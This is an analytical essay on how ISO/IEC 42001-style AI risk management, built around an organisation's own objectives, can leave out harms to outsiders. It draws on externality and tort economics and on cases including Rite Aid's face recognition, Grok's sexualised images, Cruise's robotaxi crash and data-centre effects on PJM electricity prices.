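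ISO/IEC 42005 is worded more weakly than ISO/IEC 42001 in one respect. In ISO/IEC 42005, an impact assessment is a process in which an organisation's impacts "are considered", whereas in ISO/IEC 42001 they are "identified, evaluated and addressed". The introduction to ISO/IEC 42005 describes how organisations can assure affected people that they have considered the impacts appropriately, and how governing bodies can keep AI in line with "company values and goals". A company could follow this guidance conscientiously and still conclude that a harm to outsiders is compatible with its goals.

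The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, which ISO (2025) circulated in January 2025, lists an organisation's objectives among the internal factors that may shape the impact assessment process. It also lists risk appetite, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take. The draft lets an organisation limit full impact assessments to "high-risk" systems, provided that it documents what it means by that term. The organisation can use a shorter assessment to sort its systems.

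A company with hundreds of AI tools should spend less time assessing its spam filter than assessing a system that accuses people of theft. But the company decides for itself what counts as "high-risk". If its definition refers to money or reputation, a system that hurts many people who cannot easily complain may only ever get a brief assessment.

ISO's privacy guidance, ISO/IEC 27557 (ISO, 2022), distinguishes the effects of data processing on an individual from the consequences for the organisation, such as a damaged reputation. According to its abstract, an organisation's overall risk assessment should include the organisational consequences of both privacy harms to individuals and events that damage the organisation without harming anyone's privacy. The abstract does not provide for cases where an individual is harmed and the organisation suffers no consequences. At the shop chain, this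 is the case for the 380 people who are wrongly stopped and go home without complaining.

### Two chains that could both pass an audit

The combined effect of the clauses is clearest in two chains that have the same software and results but different objectives and criteria. Both sets of objectives and criteria are invented, but ISO/IEC 42001 allows them.

| | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| AI objective | Reduce theft at the lowest cost | Reduce theft with no more than 100 wrong stops a year |
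| Criterion for accepting a risk | It costs the chain less than $50,000 a year | It is compatible with the limit of 100 |
| Impact assessment | 400 wrong stops, costing shoppers $600,000 | 400 wrong stops, costing shoppers $600,000 |
| Entry in the risk register | Compensation claims of $40,000, with the shoppers' losses noted | 300 wrong stops above the limit |
| Decision | Managers accept the risk | A second guard must check each alert before anyone approaches the shopper |

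Chain A has carried out the impact assessment, considered the results and noted the shoppers' losses in its register, so it has not hidden anything. The losses have no effect there because its criterion counts only the chain's own costs. Chain B's extra check would take little work, since 1,000 alerts a year is fewer than three a day across the whole chain, but Chain A has no reason to introduce it.

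A demanding auditor might successfully challenge whether Chain A has "addressed" the harm, but nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 clearly requires a different decision. The standard requires an organisation to find out how its AI systems may affect outsiders, document the results and consider them. The organisation must also assess the consequences for individuals and societies of every risk it identifies, and have its managers approve the remaining risks. It chooses its own objectives, its criteria and how much weight to give other people's losses. Both chains could therefore hold the same certificate, and a shopper could not use it to tell them apart.

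### What companies put on record

Companies' practices may differ from what the standard allows. Most companies keep their risk registers private, so researchers have used documents that companies must publish by law. Public companies in the United States file a Form 10-K each year with the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The form includes a section on the most significant risks to the company or its securities.

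Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these filings, from over 7,000 companies, for terms related to AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In the 2024 filings, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, which suggests many saw AI mainly as an outside risk to their business.

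To find out which risks companies meant, the researchers read the AI-related sentences in 50 of the 2024 filings. They chose 10 of the largest technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time and did not mention AI in their business section. They removed irrelevant sentences and classified the remaining 444, each of which could belong to more than one category.

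| Type of AI risk | Average sentences per filing, all groups | Average sentences per filing, large technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 11 | 17 |
| Competitive | 8 | 11 |
| Societal | 5 | 8 |
| Reputational | 2 | 2 |

The overall averages are too high to cover all 50 filings, since an average of 11 legal sentences would total 550. They may leave out companies that did not mention a category. The order of the categories is more informative than the exact figures, and it agrees with earlier studies, in which legal, competitive and cybersecurity risks were also among the most common.

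Even the "societal" category overstates how much companies wrote about harm to other people. Its most common themes were misuse by others, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and the company's own privacy and security problems. In many of these cases the company is a victim. About 30% of companies in both the large technology group and the random sample mentioned discrimination or toxic content, which is closer to the shoppers' problem. But a company may mention bias because it is expensive to address. Cognizant, an IT services company, wrote that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias could be "costly, and potentially impact our profit margins".

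Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no disclosures about environmental harm from AI, livelihoods lost to it, dangerous AI capabilities or pollution of the information ecosystem. Large technology companies also tended to attribute societal risks to other people's misuse of their products and rarely acknowledged their own part in creating those risks.

These findings fit the argument about objectives, but they are weak evidence about internal registers. Companies write 10-K filings for investors, and the law requires them to disclose risks that are material to the company or its securities. A company could do excellent impact assessments and have no reason to mention them there. Its lawyers may also discourage it from admitting faults that could be used against it in court. Research on climate change similarly found that companies often under-reported climate risks in these filings until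 regulators intervened.

Studies of internal practice are closer to the question but much smaller. *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation*, a 2023 paper, describes focus groups on how organisations assess risks to personal data. Participants reported that organisations, mostly commercial ones, prioritised direct effects on the business, such as fines and lost customers. They also described a poor understanding of harm to individuals and a tendency to treat only physical or financial harm as tangible. These are participants' impressions and concern privacy. But privacy assessments are supposed to be about the individual, so a similar focus on the business in AI impact assessments would not be surprising.

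*TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK arm of TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics company, was implementing ISO/IEC 42001. The company had built an AI assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents. It handled AI risks within its existing process for assessing information security risks by likelihood and impact. It monitored usage by the number of messages and users, the average response time and the number of messages per session. It planned regular interviews with the groups of staff whose use of AI could benefit the company most.

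None of those indicators would detect harm to an outsider. This is a mild criticism, because an internal assistant has few chances to harm outsiders, and the company regarded the indicators as a starting point for measures of performance and safety. The case still shows how a company can fit AI into a system built to protect its own information. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also called ISO/IEC 42001 a harmonised standard that would help the company comply with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC do not intend it to be one, so a company that believes it is may overestimate what its certificate covers.

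*CORTEX* (2025) cites a study in logistics and another in clinical settings that found improvements in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations implemented the standard. These all benefit the organisation, which could gain them while still harming as many outsiders as before.

*CEDAR-42001* (2026) tested a method for judging how well an organisation meets the standard, using 159 questions and a fictional organisation called Meridian. Meridian conformed on 89.9% of the items, but only 34.3% of the conforming items met the paper's baseline for high assurance, which depends on how mature the underlying practice is. Because Meridian is invented, the figures can't be used to estimate how common this gap is in real companies, but they illustrate how an organisation can meet a requirement on paper while its practice is immature. The paper recommends trying the method on working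 management systems, with several assessors. To learn what happens to outsiders, those assessors would also have to compare each company's impact assessments with its risk register to find harms that appear in only one of them.

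## Costs the organisation does not bear

Most of what wrongly stopped shoppers lose never appears in the shop chain's accounts. Economists call such a loss an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside an activity and that the decision-maker leaves out of its prices or plans. Laws and markets can make the organisation bear some of these costs. How much they shift largely determines how much an objective-relative definition of risk leaves out in practice.

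### Private and social results

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist Arthur Pigou distinguished the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, from its social net product, which includes its effects on everyone else. Industrialists are generally interested only in the private product, so they invest wherever private returns are highest. This is best for society only if private and social returns are equal. Pigou traced the difference between the two products to side effects for which nobody can charge or claim compensation.

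A loss that the organisation has already compensated for is not an externality, because the organisation now bears the cost. A loss that comes only from a change in price is also not an externality in the usual sense. If a new restaurant buys so much fish that the price rises, other diners pay more, but the fishermen receive the extra money. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and usually see no reason to correct it.

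Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that economists were wrong to ask how to restrain whoever causes a harm, because restraining them does harm too. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, but stopping the machinery would hurt the confectioner. "The problem is to avoid the more serious harm", Coase wrote, in a passage quoted at the start of the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023), an introduction to his argument. If bargaining is easy, the neighbours can find the cheapest solution themselves. The doctor might pay the confectioner to move the machines, or the confectioner might pay the doctor to put up with them.

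### The shop chain's full account

With the figures in the shop example, it is easy to see which harm is more serious:

| Per year | Chain | Shoppers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in theft | +$300,000 | – | +$300,000 |
| Losses from wrong stops | – | −$600,000 | −$600,000 |
| Compensation | −$40,000 | +$40,000 | $0 |
| Result | +$260,000 | −$560,000 | −$300,000 |

The chain's own risk register shows a gain of $260,000, but the chain and its shoppers together lose $300,000. Compensating shoppers, or passing on some of the savings through lower prices, would move money from the chain to its shoppers without changing the total loss.

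The total depends heavily on the assumed loss of $1,500 per wrong stop. At $750 it would be zero, and below $750 the system would do more good than harm. If the chain paid the same compensation, its own result would be $260,000 in every case, so a manager who looked only at that figure could not tell whether the system was beneficial or harmful.

The gap also affects which precautions seem worthwhile. Suppose a second guard could check each of the 1,000 alerts for $20, or $20,000 a year. The check would pay for itself by preventing 14 wrong stops if the chain counted shoppers' losses, but it would have to prevent 200 if the chain counted only its own average cost of $100 per wrong stop.

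Shoppers can hardly bargain for the check as the neighbours in Coase's examples might. Their net loss is 56 cents a visit, and nobody knows in advance which 400 visits will end in a wrong stop. Organising shoppers to negotiate would cost far more than 56 cents each.

### How outside costs reach the organisation

An organisation "internalises" a cost when it has to pay for harm that others previously bore, so that the harm affects its objectives. This can happen in several ways, each under different conditions.

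| Channel | What the organisation pays | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Damages to victims | Victims notice the harm, sue and prove its cause |
| Fines | A penalty to the state | The conduct is illegal and an authority discovers it |
| Reputation | Lost customers, staff or investors | These people hear of the harm, care about it and can go elsewhere |
| Insurance | A higher premium | The organisation buys cover and the insurer can judge the risk |
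| Taxes | A charge for each unit of harm | The state can measure the harm and set a rate |

Liability works badly when many people each lose a little. Few shoppers will hire a lawyer over $1,500. Since only one in twenty complains, the chain would have to pay each complainant $30,000, twenty times the loss, to bear the full cost of its wrong stops. Punitive damages can raise awards that high, but the 380 shoppers who stay silent would still get nothing. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who escape detection from those who cannot pay. Larger awards can correct the incentives of a rich company that victims seldom sue, but they have no effect on a company already facing bankruptcy.

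Victims may also be unable to prove what caused their loss. A guard might tell a shopper that they looked suspicious and never mention the software. A regulator with the chain's records could still show that the system produces 400 wrong stops a year, so fines and taxes can work where individual lawsuits fail. But the chain holds the records, and it has little reason to keep good ones if each wrong stop costs it money.

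Harms that appear late have less influence on today's decisions. A company that discounts future costs at 7% a year treats a $1 million claim due in 30 years as a cost of about $131,000 today. The managers who made the decision will probably have left by then, and the company may no longer exist.

Competition can put an organisation at a disadvantage for counting costs that its rivals ignore. A chain that pays for the second guard has higher costs than one that does not, and shoppers who cannot see the difference will not reward it. A tax of $1,500 per wrong stop, charged to every chain, would remove this disadvantage, except for companies whose competitors operate in another country. Liability insurance does not solve the problem by itself, because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, so harm for which nobody claims does not raise the premium.

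### Damage larger than the company

Even when victims sue and win, a company cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this limit changes behaviour. Someone with $30,000 has no more to lose from causing $100,000 of damage than from causing $30,000, because either accident would take everything they own.

In Shavell's model, a company takes care that costs *x*. An accident has probability *p*(*x*), which falls as care increases, and causes a loss *L*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

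*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

Under strict liability, a company must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. If its assets *y* are smaller than *L*, and it is neutral about risk, it will minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

An organisation that does not have to pay in full for the harm it causes takes too little care, and one with few enough assets takes none. Such an organisation may also enter a dangerous business that it would otherwise avoid.

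Suppose an AI developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year, but the developer's is at most $1 million, because it can lose no more than the $10 billion it has. A precaution that costs $5 million a year and halves the probability would save society $50 million a year on average but save the developer at most $500,000, so a developer that considers only its own finances would refuse it.

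Shavell found that a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less than due care, gives a stronger incentive to be careful than strict liability does. If the precaution costs $700,000 a year instead, the developer still refuses it under strict liability, because it would spend $700,000 to save $500,000. Under negligence, if a court would count the precaution as due care, the developer takes it, because doing so frees it from the whole $1 million. But it then pays nothing towards the remaining expected loss of $50 million a year, so it has too little reason to consider whether to run the system at all.

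### Proposed remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is compulsory insurance. If the developer had to insure against the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $100 million a year, and the cost would appear in its accounts. The developer would not buy this cover voluntarily. As Shavell explained, when someone with $30,000 insures against $100,000 of damage, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would otherwise leave to the victims.

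Compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is and adjust the premium. Otherwise, in Shavell's model, a fully insured company takes no care. Insurers can check whether a factory has sprinklers more easily than whether it trains its staff well, and judging an AI developer's testing is probably more like judging staff training. The insurer's assets are also limited. An insurer that could pay out at most $100 billion would have an expected loss of only $10 million a year from the developer's disaster, a tenth of society's expected loss.

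A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this excludes some that should be allowed to operate. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that might cause millions of dollars of damage but whose expected losses are about $100,000. An owner might be willing to pay the $100,000 but not own $2 million. Shavell (2005) returned to this objection in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. It also applies to insurance requirements if poorer companies cannot afford the premiums.

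In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages that "pull forward" the expected cost of disasters too large to compensate. A court would award them when an AI system does limited harm but reveals a danger of much worse. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would combine these damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

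In a simplified version, a court would make the developer bear society's expected loss of $100 million a year by dividing that sum by the yearly chance of a near miss to set the damages. If the chance is 1 in 50, the damages are $5 billion, which the developer can pay. If it is 1 in 1,000, they are $100 billion, ten times what the developer is worth, so it again could not pay in full. In this example, the scheme works fully only if near misses are at least a hundred times as likely as the disaster.

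Weil accepts that the scheme would work poorly if developers expected near misses to be rare. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the danger behind them. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil answered that damages should depend heavily on how closely the small accidents are linked to that danger, so that a developer gains little by preventing only harmless failures. That is sensible, but a court would have to estimate the strength of this link and the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts on each side would disagree by large factors.

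Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see a smaller role for liability, filling gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability addresses the central problem directly. Regulation has one clear advantage, since a company must take the required precautions whether or not it could pay for an accident. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and Shavell noted that a company that complies still pays nothing for the harm it can be expected to cause. He suggested using several remedies together because each has faults.

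### Data centres and other people's electricity bills

Economists can measure some of AI's costs to outsiders fairly directly. PJM Interconnection runs the wholesale electricity market in a region from New Jersey to the Chicago area. Besides electricity, PJM buys "capacity", a commitment by power stations to be available when demand is highest. It forecasts peak demand and buys capacity at auction, and customers eventually pay for it.

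Every winning power station in an area receives the same price, so a new buyer can raise costs for everyone. Suppose existing customers need 100 units at $10 each, and a newcomer's demand for 10 more pushes the price to $20. The newcomer pays $200, but existing customers together pay an extra $1,000. In PJM's auctions, the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day to $269.92, then stayed above $320 in the next three auctions, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report by New Jersey's utility regulator (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026).

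PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much of the cost comes from data centres by comparing each auction's actual revenue with what it would have raised if PJM had left existing and forecast data centres out of its demand forecast. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest auction to data centres, and $29.4 billion, or 46.2%, of the cost of the last four. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, almost 11% more than the $103.40 it would have cost without the data centres' effect on capacity costs. The trade publication Utility Dive (2026) pointed out that the estimate leaves out any effect on the price of electricity itself or on transmission costs.

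These figures cover all data centres, including those that do not run AI, and they include what data centres themselves pay. *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026), written for an Illinois consumer group, called the $29.4 billion a cost to consumers, but other customers' share is smaller. The latest auction allowed for 21,470 megawatts of data-centre demand. At $325 per megawatt per day, data centres would pay about $2.5 billion a year for that capacity, leaving other customers to pay roughly $3.8 billion of the extra $6.3 billion.

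Other customers also bear the risk that the forecasts are wrong. About $6.2 billion of the data-centre costs in the December 2025 auction came from data centres not yet built, Utility Dive reported. If they never open, PJM will still have bought the capacity. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) argued that PJM should not treat other customers as "a free source of insurance for data centers". By November 2026, utilities had lowered their forecasts so much that a planned purchase of backup power could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to 630 (Howland 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Monitoring Analytics and state ratepayer advocates then asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

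Much of this cost is a price effect, since power station owners receive what customers lose. The monitor calls it a "wealth transfer". Lee and Schmalz (2026), in *Data Centers and Electricity Bills*, argue that such transfers also reduce efficiency when households cannot easily borrow or move somewhere cheaper. A greater risk of power cuts is a more conventional externality, because it is a loss to customers that no power station owner receives as income. The auction for 2027–28 fell 6,517 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target, and the monitor blames data-centre growth for the tight supply.

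State rules determine how quickly increases in capacity prices reach household bills. In states that have fully opened electricity supply to competition, the increases pass directly to customers on the default tariff, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project's *Ratepayer protection reality part 1*. Elsewhere, utilities negotiate rates with regulators. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), which reviews nearly 50 regulatory proceedings, casts doubt on utilities' claims that they keep data centres' costs out of other customers' bills.

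The monitor wants data centres to buy capacity in a separate auction, so that they pay the costs that now fall on others. In August 2026 PJM proposed a milder change to federal regulators. From June 2027, large new customers that do not supply their own capacity would lose power first when the grid is under strain, and PJM would no longer count them when deciding how much capacity to buy.

### Adding up gains and losses

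A total can also hide losses to particular groups. When a higher electricity price only moves money from customers to power station owners, the total is zero even if households are billions of dollars worse off. At the shop chain, the total would turn positive if the system reduced theft by $700,000 instead of $300,000, although guards would still stop the same 400 innocent people. Adding up dollars also tends to undervalue harm to the poor, because an hour's detention costs them less in lost wages. A total also does not reflect whether the people who bear the risk agreed to it.

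These are good reasons not to let the total decide the matter, but weaker reasons for leaving it out. Giving no figure for shoppers' losses in effect values them at zero. Once an analyst writes $560,000 next to the chain's gain, managers who ignore it have to explain why, and critics can dispute the assumed $1,500. The analyst can also break the figure down to show that, before compensation, wrong stops cost members of the minority an average of $1.80 per visit and everyone else 30 cents.

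## Harm to people who never used the system

The wrongly stopped shoppers buy groceries from the chain, but they do not buy or use its face-recognition system, so they have fewer defences than someone who buys an AI product. A dissatisfied buyer can demand a refund, cancel a subscription or go to a competitor, each of which costs the provider money.

### Four kinds of non-user

Some AI systems help make decisions about people, such as whether a landlord accepts them as tenants. Others produce pictures or descriptions of people. Machines such as driverless cars can hurt whoever is nearby. AI can also change someone's work or community without processing any information about them, as when a translator's clients switch to machine translation.

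| Non-user | Contract covering the system | Ways to avoid it | What they are likely to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone it decides about, such as a would-be tenant | Usually none, since the software firm's contract is with the landlord | Apply elsewhere, where the landlord may use the same software | The decision, but often not the software's part in it |
| Someone it depicts or describes, such as a woman in an altered photo | None | Almost none, because anyone with a photo can upload it | Nothing, until they come across the picture |
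| Someone physically near it, such as a pedestrian | None | Keep away from roads | That the machine is there, but not how often it fails |
| Someone whose work or community it changes, such as a translator | None | Retrain or move | That their income has fallen, but perhaps not why |

The same person can be a user one day and a non-user the next. For example, a woman who subscribes to an image generator is still a non-user when a stranger uses it to alter her photo.

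The contrast with customers is one of degree. Few customers read the terms they accept, and some have no real alternative to a product. Shoppers can switch to another chain, but this puts pressure on the first chain only if they know about the cameras, and the option doesn't help someone who lives near only one shop.

### Rite Aid's false matches

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran a system much like the one in the shop example. It used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters between 2012 and 2020, according to *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023), a summary by the privacy campaign group EPIC. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the system falsely tagged shoppers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of colour. Rite Aid used the system in hundreds of stores,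 according to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023). It produced thousands of false matches, according to Law360's *FTC Places 5-Year Ban On Rite Aid Using AI Facial Recognition Software* (2023).

Shoppers had little chance to object to Rite Aid's facial recognition system. The FTC said the company did not notify them and built its database of alleged shoplifters from low-quality images, often from security cameras (Bloomberg Law, *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse*, 2023). EPIC adds that Rite Aid did not assess the system's accuracy or bias, and used it disproportionately in neighbourhoods where white people were not the largest group.

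In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for five years, and to set up a monitoring programme if it wanted to use such systems for certain purposes afterwards. Zboraj notes in *Rite Aid Banned From Using Facial Recognition as Part of FTC Settlement* that the company disagreed with the allegations. No court ruled on them because Rite Aid settled.

The false matches probably had little effect on Rite Aid's objectives while the system was running. A false alert wastes an employee's time and may lose a customer. But the company kept the system for eight years without finding out how often it was wrong, which suggests that the errors did not hurt the business enough to prompt an investigation. The ban came three years after Rite Aid stopped using the system.

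A defender of objective-relative risk could answer that Rite Aid should have anticipated FTC action. It was already under a 2010 FTC order, and the FTC accused it of breaching that settlement as well as consumer law, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Any company that wants to obey the law should therefore have listed the system as a risk. This is right, and a good compliance department might have prevented much of the harm, but the entry would have measured the risk of FTC action rather than the harm to shoppers.

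### Grok and images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In December 2025 its image generation and editing features became available to all users, according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). People could ask Grok's public account to alter a photo of somebody else, and the account would post the result for everyone to see. Many asked it to remove the clothes from photos of women and children.

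In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images made by Grok in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

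The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classified about 65% as sexualised, including 101 images of children. Scaling up these figures gave the widely reported estimates of three million sexualised images and 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

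Neither total is a count of victims, because one person could appear in many images and the group included people in swimwear or underwear, whether or not they were real or had agreed. A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), examined over 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% presented as women. Still, Grok almost certainly sexualised real women on a very large scale.

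These women and children had no way to opt out. Three teenagers in Tennessee are suing over sexual images, and the abusers had made those of one plaintiff from her school yearbook and homecoming photos. Complaining afterwards achieved little for many. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could still view the image.

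At the time, the harm may have helped the company meet its objectives. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that engagement was the highest in the network's history. Bier did not mention the images, and other news may have contributed to the record. Musk also praised the growth in users. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026, and Virginia's attorney general alleges that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" meant to attract users to a lagging product.

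The company blames its users, saying in a statement that people who tried to make this material deliberately broke its terms and worked to get around its safeguards, which it said it promptly tightened (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The courts have not yet decided between these accounts. The first restriction, on 8 January, does not help the company's case. It limited image creation on X to paying users, which sharply cut the number of images but kept the feature as a reason to subscribe. About a week later, X stopped Grok's public account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing, but Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

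Malaysia and Indonesia then temporarily blocked Grok. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, it told the SEC that legal risks linked to Grok exceeded €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). By then the harm threatened the company's objectives, so an objective-relative risk register would have included it, but only months after the women in the pictures had been harmed.

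Regulators have been even slower. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January and in October narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. Reuters found that Grok was still sexualising images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, as cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images because the Online Safety Act did not cover it, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. In July the MP Jess Asato, whom Grok had depicted, asked the High Court to order xAI to build in permanent safeguards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

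The EU's Digital Services Act defines risk by harm and requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for the public. X has published three annual reports under this law, but none of them assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The European Commission is still investigating. The case suggests that defining risk by harm does little to protect people who never used a system if the company decides which of its systems to assess.

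### A pedestrian in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

This harm worked against Cruise's objectives. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the United States. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, although it cited growing competition and the cost of expanding.

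Unlike the harm to Rite Aid's shoppers, the woman's injury was hard to overlook and happened in a public street, and Cruise needed a permit that a public authority could withdraw. Cruise therefore had strong reasons to prevent such accidents whatever definition of risk it used. But it also had a reason to hide the details. Its first written report to the federal road-safety agency left out the dragging, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. When California suspended Cruise's permits, it also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. An organisation that loses heavily when outsiders' injuries become known can protect its objectives by preventing the injuries or by hiding them.

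### What incident databases can show

These three cases don't show how often the people harmed by AI are non-users. Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from AI, don't always record this either. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs one such database. Its entry on Grok, OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), gives the totals of three million and 23,000 images but not how many people they depicted, or how many of those people had never used Grok.

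Counting database entries would not fill this gap, because the share of incidents that hurt non-users could be very different from non-users' share of the victims. One incident may cover millions of images and another a single car crash. Databases that rely on news reports also miss harms that nobody notices. They probably undercount non-users more than users, because users know which product failed them, while people like Rite Aid's shoppers may not have known that software had picked them out.

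### Who is exposed, who decides and who benefits

Even if non-users turned out to be a small share of victims, an organisation would still need a reason for imposing risks on them. *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (Hermansson and Hansson, 2007) separates three roles: people exposed to a risk, people who decide on it and people who benefit from it. One person can have all three roles, such as a climber who decides to climb, enjoys it and may fall. Ethical problems usually start when different people have these roles.

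Their model comes with seven questions, which are easy to apply to the shop chain:

| Question | Answer for the shop chain |
|---|---|
| Do the people exposed to the risk benefit from it? | Only if the chain passes on some of its savings |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | The chain gains $260,000, while a minority that makes 20% of visits suffers 60% of the wrong stops |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? | Yes, since 380 of the 400 people wrongly stopped receive nothing |
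| Do the people exposed decide on the risk? | No |
| Do they have all the relevant information? | Not unless the chain publishes its error rate |
| Are there some whom nobody can inform or include? | Yes, such as small children and people who have not yet visited |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? | Yes |

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) turns these roles into a procedure. An analyst lists everyone concerned and their roles, looks for ethically problematic combinations, and examines those more closely, partly by weighing each person's risks against their benefits. At the chain, managers decide and the company benefits, while shoppers bear the risk without deciding or benefiting, as did the women in Grok's pictures.

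Unlike an ISO-style risk assessment, the procedure starts with a list of people, so an analyst would have to leave shoppers off deliberately to miss them. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) gets a similar result by defining an ethical risk as one that may cause stakeholders to fail in their responsibilities to each other, and by counting people affected by others' use of a system as stakeholders. Neither approach forces a company to act on what it finds, and ISO's impact assessments do not either.

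### Consent and fair exchange

The simplest principle for protecting outsiders would require their consent before anyone exposes them to a risk, but it would forbid nearly everything. Driving a car puts every pedestrian on the route at some risk, and lighting a stove in a block of flats endangers the neighbours, so nobody could drive or cook if each of those people had a veto.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson rejects the usual view that a risk is acceptable whenever its total benefits exceed its total costs. He presumes that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and allows exceptions when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage. Drivers are allowed to endanger other people because those people may drive too, and because they gain from living in a society with cars and ambulances.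 Those who impose a risk don't need the consent of each person exposed, but they must be able to show that each person gets a fair deal, and a large gain to somebody else is not enough.

The shop example shows how this differs from a positive sum. Suppose the chain passes all its savings on through lower prices, shared equally among visits. The table gives shoppers' average result per visit, after the lower prices and any compensation. In the last row, a second guard costs $20,000 and prevents 300 of the 400 wrong stops, with the same proportion prevented in each group.

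| Effect of the system | Members of the minority | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Theft falls by $300,000 | −$1.42 | −$0.02 |
| Theft falls by $700,000 | −$1.02 | +$0.38 |
| Theft falls by $700,000, with a second guard | +$0.25 | +$0.60 |

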